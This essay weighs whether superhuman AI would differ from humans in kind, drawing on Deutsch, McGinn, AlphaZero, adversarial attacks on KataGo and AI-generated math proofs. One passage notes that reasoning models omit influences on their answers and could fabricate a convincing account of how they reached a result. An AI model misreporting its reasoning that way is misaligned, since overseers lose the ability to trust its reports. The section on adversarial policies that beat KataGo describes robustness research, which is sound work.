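Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where he said people couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. If these people couldn't learn quantum computing, he argued, not all humans would be universal explainers. Deutsch replied that except in cases such as brain damage, the obstacle must be software. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it, whereas Deutsch's relatives, who had to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who couldn't read a driving licence might likewise have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture before learning any physics, but Deutsch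 thinks they could do it.

Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores he said were about as similar as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat the twins alike because of some trait nobody had identified. That seems a strained explanation for so close a match. But even a strong genetic effect on test scores wouldn't refute him. As Pinker explained to Walker, heritability measures how much of the variation within a group comes from genetic differences. It doesn't measure what any one person could learn with a good teacher and 500 years. The twin data could look the same whether people differ only in how quickly they learn or some people can never learn certain things.

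Animals are harder for an all-or-nothing view to explain. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and leaps onto a door handle, without having seen anyone open a door that way. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. Deutsch answered that genes can give an animal a program sophisticated enough to handle situations it has never met. A wolf avoids trees it has never seen, and another wolf in its position would do the same. But a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it can't conceive of making things briefly worse to get free.

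He may be right about cats. But if we count every success that falls short of human explanation as programming, no animal could provide evidence of a partial ability to explain. It is at least as easy to imagine this ability coming in degrees as appearing all at once, and if it does come in degrees, some minds could be better at explaining than ours.

### Truths that may be closed to us

Some philosophers have argued that there are limits to what human minds can understand. Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1983 that if the mind's structure restricts the ideas it can consider, there may be truths it can never know. In 1989 Colin McGinn called this "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. By this definition, chimpanzees are closed to quantum theory.

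McGinn thought humans were probably incapable of understanding how the brain produces consciousness. We know our experiences through introspection, which shows us nothing about neurons, and observing a brain never shows us an experience. He argued that neither source, nor any reasoning from the two, would give us the concept that connects brains to experiences. Nobody has solved the problem since, but that is weak evidence that humans can't, because people have settled other problems after much longer. Greek mathematicians asked how to divide any angle into three equal parts with only an unmarked ruler and compasses, and it took about two thousand years for someone to prove that it can't be done.

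Deutsch objects that closure amounts to a belief in the supernatural. If we accept that some things make sense only to superior beings, he argues, we have no reason to reject the gods of Mount Olympus. Scientific American disagrees and calls Rees's view the more scientific of the two. McGinn's position answers Deutsch's charge, because he thought the link between brain and mind was perfectly natural but out of our reach. Quantum theory is likewise natural, even though chimpanzees can't learn it.

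Deutsch has a better objection, which is that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians did so with the Greek problem, and when they proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no step-by-step method can answer every case. Deutsch told Patel that we could still understand a law of physics even if it contained an undecidable function. We couldn't calculate all the function's values, but we could name it and study its properties, so limits on calculation need not limit understanding.

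Neither Rees nor McGinn has proved that understanding has a limit, but Deutsch can't prove that it has none. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. His demand for an explanation is a good reason to keep trying to solve a problem, though it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed. People who assume they can't solve a problem will probably stop working on it.

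### Is an upgraded human still human?

If a machine discovered the theory with 40 interacting parts, Deutsch's second step would let a person add enough memory to work with it. The result would depend on how she added the memory.

If a person's extra memory is in a separate computer, she can look up the predictions of the machine's theory without understanding it, much as a driver with satellite navigation can reach a house without learning the way. If engineers connect the memory so closely to her brain that she thinks with it, she may understand the theory. But her friends without the upgrade could follow neither her nor the machine, so the machine's thoughts would still be beyond every human who had not become partly a machine.

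Deutsch would probably reply that people have always extended their minds. He told Sana that speech, writing and arithmetic each made human explanation far more efficient, and he likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Nobody thinks that learning to write makes a person less human. He expects that if our civilisation survives a million years, our descendants will combine biological and artificial intelligence.

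That's fair, and there may be no sharp line between a pencil and a brain implant. But if unlimited upgrades count, we learn nothing about humans in particular from the comparison. A chimpanzee whose neurons someone had rearranged into a human mind could learn quantum theory too, so by the same rule chimpanzees wouldn't be limited in kind either. Rees's claim is about brains like ours today. To test it, we would have to limit the help people could use, as Genewein and colleagues do by allowing only the technology of 2010.

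### Better equipment or a better mind?

An argument published in 2026 reaches much the same conclusion as Deutsch by another route. The argument is that a superintelligence would be superior in its equipment. People who predict superintelligence usually point to faster processing, larger memories and knowledge shared instantly between copies. These all let a machine do more of what minds already do, just as a crane lifts heavier loads than a person can.

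According to the argument, a mind has exactly eight ways to deal with conflicting demands and limited resources, so once it uses all eight as well as possible, more computing can make it faster and broader but can't give it a ninth. Nobody has established that this list is complete. Even if it were, minds with the same basic operations wouldn't necessarily have the same abilities. Engineers can build any computer circuit from copies of a single kind of logic gate, but a pocket calculator can't translate a novel. Chimpanzee neurons also work much like human ones, despite the difference in the two species' abilities.

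The argument's other main point is that an idea a machine can't explain to any person, even one with unlimited time and background, may be noise rather than intelligence. One answer is that people could still test the idea. If a machine kept designing medicines that cured patients, and doctors never understood how it chose them, its results would be good evidence that it was thinking about something real. An idea might also be explicable in principle but too long for anyone to take in, like a correct proof with a trillion steps, which wouldn't be noise even though nobody could live long enough to read it.

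### How much of the disagreement is real?

Part of the disagreement is about whether to read "in kind" strictly or practically. Deutsch denies that there are thoughts humans could *never* follow. Bostrom defines quality superintelligence by what humans can't do in practice, and Deutsch accepts that some tasks are beyond us in that sense. He gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns home. People couldn't solve many versions of it in the age of the universe. Deutsch calls this a limit of speed, but on the practical reading it is a difference in kind.

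Deutsch still disagrees with Rees, Fodor and McGinn about the strict reading, and no evidence available today can settle the question. The practical reading matters more to people who may have to live with the decisions of such machines. If a machine's reasoning would take 35,000 years to follow, it makes little difference to them that someone could eventually follow it.

The practical question is whether important ideas can usually be made short enough for a person to learn. Physics gives some hope, because a few equations cover an enormous range of events. Deutsch told Sana that the things still inaccessible to us are "crude and simple". The sun is far bigger than we are, yet physicists can predict its behaviour a billion years ahead.

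That may be true of stars, but it is less likely to be true of an advanced machine's own thinking. Deutsch says he can't predict humanity even one year ahead, because nobody knows what people will discover. A machine that knew far more than we do would be even harder to predict. People might be able to learn every law of physics it found and still be unable to follow its reasons for a particular decision, if those reasons depended on millions of details that couldn't be summarised briefly.

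### What would convince Deutsch?

Deutsch doesn't think the question arises with today's machines. He told The Spectator that AI companies are nowhere near AGI and that existing language models aren't the way to reach it. He told Sana that the models let him write perhaps twice as fast, but are developing in almost the opposite direction from AGI.

In the Sana interview, Deutsch said that the first sign of AGI would be a theory, in a book or paper, rather than a machine's behaviour. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it. Yet he later accepted a test based on what a machine does. In a public conversation on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked him about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, that had solved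 quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes Altman as adding that the model could also "tell you its story", including why it had decided to work on that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

For David Deutsch, the story behind a solution matters as much as the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. He thinks science begins when someone notices a problem and guesses at an explanation, and that testing comes only after that. Demis Hassabis set a similar standard in February 2026. Observer's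 *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he expects AGI to show "true creativity", which in science includes asking the right questions as well as solving someone else's conjecture.

The model's story of how it came to the problem would be the weakest part of the evidence. Physicists could check a theory of quantum gravity against calculations and experiments, but a model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could easily write a convincing story. Reasoning models already leave out things that influenced their answers. A record of what the model did before it found the solution, including the problems it dropped and its reasons at the time, would be much harder to fake.

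Passing the test would show that a machine was a general intelligence, but not that its thoughts were beyond us. Deutsch's view would look stronger if physicists could learn the new theory from GPT-8, as grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas about chess. Rees's view would look stronger if the theory kept making correct predictions but generations of physicists failed to understand it, even with the machine teaching them. Even then, Deutsch could say they needed more time.

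## Where machines already beat people, is the difference one of kind?

Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go for years, though no machine has solved quantum gravity. In 2026 language models also began to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Games and proofs make good tests because a game has a winner and a proof is either right or wrong. They also leave a record that people can study to see how the machine succeeded and try to learn from its methods.

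### Intuition and search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network looks at a position once and produces a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move seems, and an estimate of who will win. A search routine then explores what might happen next. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

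*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average estimate for the positions the search has reached through that move, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. The search has tried this move *n* times and all the moves together *N* times. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 36 times. The obvious move has a probability of 0.6, an average of 0.50 and 29 tries, so its value is 0.50 + 0.6 × 6/30 = 0.62. A strange-looking move has a probability of 0.1, an average of 0.55 and two tries, so its value is 0.55 + 0.1 × 6/3 = 0.75. The search tries the strange-looking move next, and AlphaZero will probably play it if the results stay good.

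Training then adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search ranked highest. The network learns to quickly suggest good moves that the search takes longer to find. A human player's skill moves from System 2 to System 1 in much the same way.

### What happens without the search

The network can also play without search, so researchers can measure how much of a program's strength comes from search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) made this measurement in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. They used Elo ratings, in which a player who is *d* points behind has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

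| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | 3,739 |
| Version that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost as strong as the program that beat the European champion. Search added 2,130 Elo points, so the network would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program. AlphaGo Zero could play at roughly professional level without looking ahead, but it needed search to go far beyond that.

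Search is the part a patient person could imitate. The full program had five seconds for each move, enough to examine roughly 20,000 positions. A professional who spent ten seconds on each position would need about 56 hours for one move, and nearly eight months without sleep for the hundred or so moves one player makes in a game. That extra time might let the professional match the program if their ten-second impressions were as good as the network's, but it might not be enough if they were worse.

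In chess, good judgement can make up for a large disadvantage in speed. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time.

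On the strict reading, no victory at chess or Go could show a difference in kind, because both games have a finite number of positions and a person with unlimited time and paper could work out the best move in every one. On the practical reading, the answer depends on how much time the humans get. The best programs play better than any person in an ordinary game, but no team of professionals has had a year to play one against them.

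### What players learned from the programs

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move that, by its own estimate, a human professional had a one in 10,000 chance of playing. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and players came to admire the move. Kahneman was right that chess programs had stopped needing grandmasters as partners, but people can still learn from the programs.

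*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used a modern Go program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance if the player had made the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories. Professionals also began to make more moves that had not appeared in any earlier game, and the quality of these new moves improved.

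Using a program as the judge favours players who have memorised the moves programs tend to play, and some of the new moves were probably copies. The study therefore shows that people can adopt a machine's discoveries, but it is weaker evidence that they understand them.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for understanding in AlphaZero by searching the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that seemed to contain something missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

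Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in chess positions that illustrated these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions, though some improved much more than others. The study had few players and no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

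The experiment suggests that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. It can't show that they could learn all of them, because the researchers had already discarded any idea that the weaker program couldn't learn. If AlphaZero had ideas that no human could grasp, this filter might well have removed them.

### How an amateur can beat a superhuman program

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exploited this rule by training a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that was stronger than any human. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs can easily beat it.

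The attacking program wins by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, beat a program based on KataGo in 14 of 15 games.

The attacking program won most games even when KataGo could examine ten million positions before each move. An amateur can see the danger by counting the empty points around the ring. On the practical reading, people outperform the program in kind in these positions, because no realistic amount of extra search would save it. The difference is not one of kind on the strict reading, since a complete search would find the right move.

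KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others, and new attacks beat all three. KataGo had evidently learned to judge whether a group is safe by rules that work in nearly every normal game but differ from the real rule. This supports Kahneman's view that a program can play Go superbly without understanding it as people do. But grandmasters learned something about chess from AlphaZero, so the programs must have learned more than a collection of tricks.

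### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematicians already knew the answers to the problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, which models have now mastered. An open problem is a better test because no human has solved it. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most important and difficult.

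Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different software, Astra solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts. It made 172 unsuccessful attempts at the remaining problems, trying most of them two to five times. Including failed attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000.

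By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and covered 372 problems or groups of related problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed some success on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

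One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, would put all the important zeros on a single line. The model's 199-page proof rules out zeros in two bands on either side of that line, where earlier mathematicians had excluded only regions that grew ever thinner. As a result, the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* should be wrong by at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^80, that is about 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 10^40. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a human who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

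### How much of it has anyone checked?

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI had repaired 14 others by 10 October, and they consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

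They also report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. The zeta function result is one of these, and someone outside OpenAI has rechecked its Lean proof. Many of the remaining results may well be right, but they need much more human checking.

How the model found the proofs is harder to verify. OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

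The same model had produced OpenAI's most famous claim a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The model found a flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a written proof and a version in Lean. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct, though the institute offering a $1 million prize for a solution had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it.

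### Verified but not understood

A Lean proof is a list of tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, someone writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and rewrites their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel can confirm this, and a million other such steps, without any information about why people care about even numbers.

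People still have to make sure that the computer is checking the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*k* + *b*^*k* = *c*^*k* when *k* is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would disprove the statement, and Lean would rightly accept the disproof. This is why Bloom reviewed the statements Epoch AI wrote for its benchmark. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done the same for OpenAI's release as a whole, though the zeta function statement is only nine lines long, so there are few places to make a mistake.

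Checking a proof also differs from understanding it, because a computer needs details that experts leave out. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI notes that the written proof is 18 pages long, but the computer-checkable Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 139 days without sleep to finish the Lean version, and would probably understand less than an expert who had spent a week on the 18 pages.

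The Navier–Stokes proof is hard to follow as written. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians had been working on it for only two weeks, so their difficulty is better evidence of bad writing than of limits to the human mind.

### New ideas or wider knowledge?

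Mathematicians have reached different verdicts on different results. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that if two players play many copies of certain quantum games at once, their chance of winning them all falls at least at a modest rate. He thought it should fall exponentially but couldn't prove it. An OpenAI model later proved that it does, starting where his proof had stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says the new proof gets past the limits of his approach by using techniques that specialists in other areas of mathematics probably knew between them.

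The proof about the zeta function seems to be partly of this kind, since the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. But combining known methods can itself be a major discovery. According to Leech and colleagues, the mathematician Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

A result by an unreleased version of Claude may contain something newer. In Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, says that a problem about prime numbers had needed "a new real idea", which the model seemed to have supplied. Maynard is not easily impressed, since he also told NPR how hard it was to learn anything from the Navier–Stokes proof.

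People may sometimes miss an answer because they don't look for it, rather than because they can't understand it. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI helped find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, but believing it may have discouraged them from looking.

### Could people have found these proofs?

On the strict reading, no such proof can show that a machine surpasses us in kind. A person with unlimited time could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each was a valid proof. They would eventually find any proof that exists, though they might not understand it.

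The practical reading requires comparing effort. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on the problem, or about 100 billion words. Ten thousand people typing 40 words a minute would need about two working years to write that much. Mathematicians think more slowly than they type, but two years is well within the ten years that Genewein and colleagues allow tens of thousands of experts. Mathematicians were also already closing in on the problem. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next of the prize problems to fall. Speed and numbers therefore best explain the achievement.

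The October results are harder to explain this way. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. One person working full-time could type that much in between two months and three years. Experts had surely spent longer than that on the most famous of these problems, so a faster version of one of those experts might also have failed.

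The model's main advantage may be that it knows techniques from far more fields than any one mathematician. A large team of specialists would know them too, but might need years to realise which of their methods fitted together. No team of that size has worked on one of these problems for a decade, so nobody knows how many of the 372 such a team would have solved.
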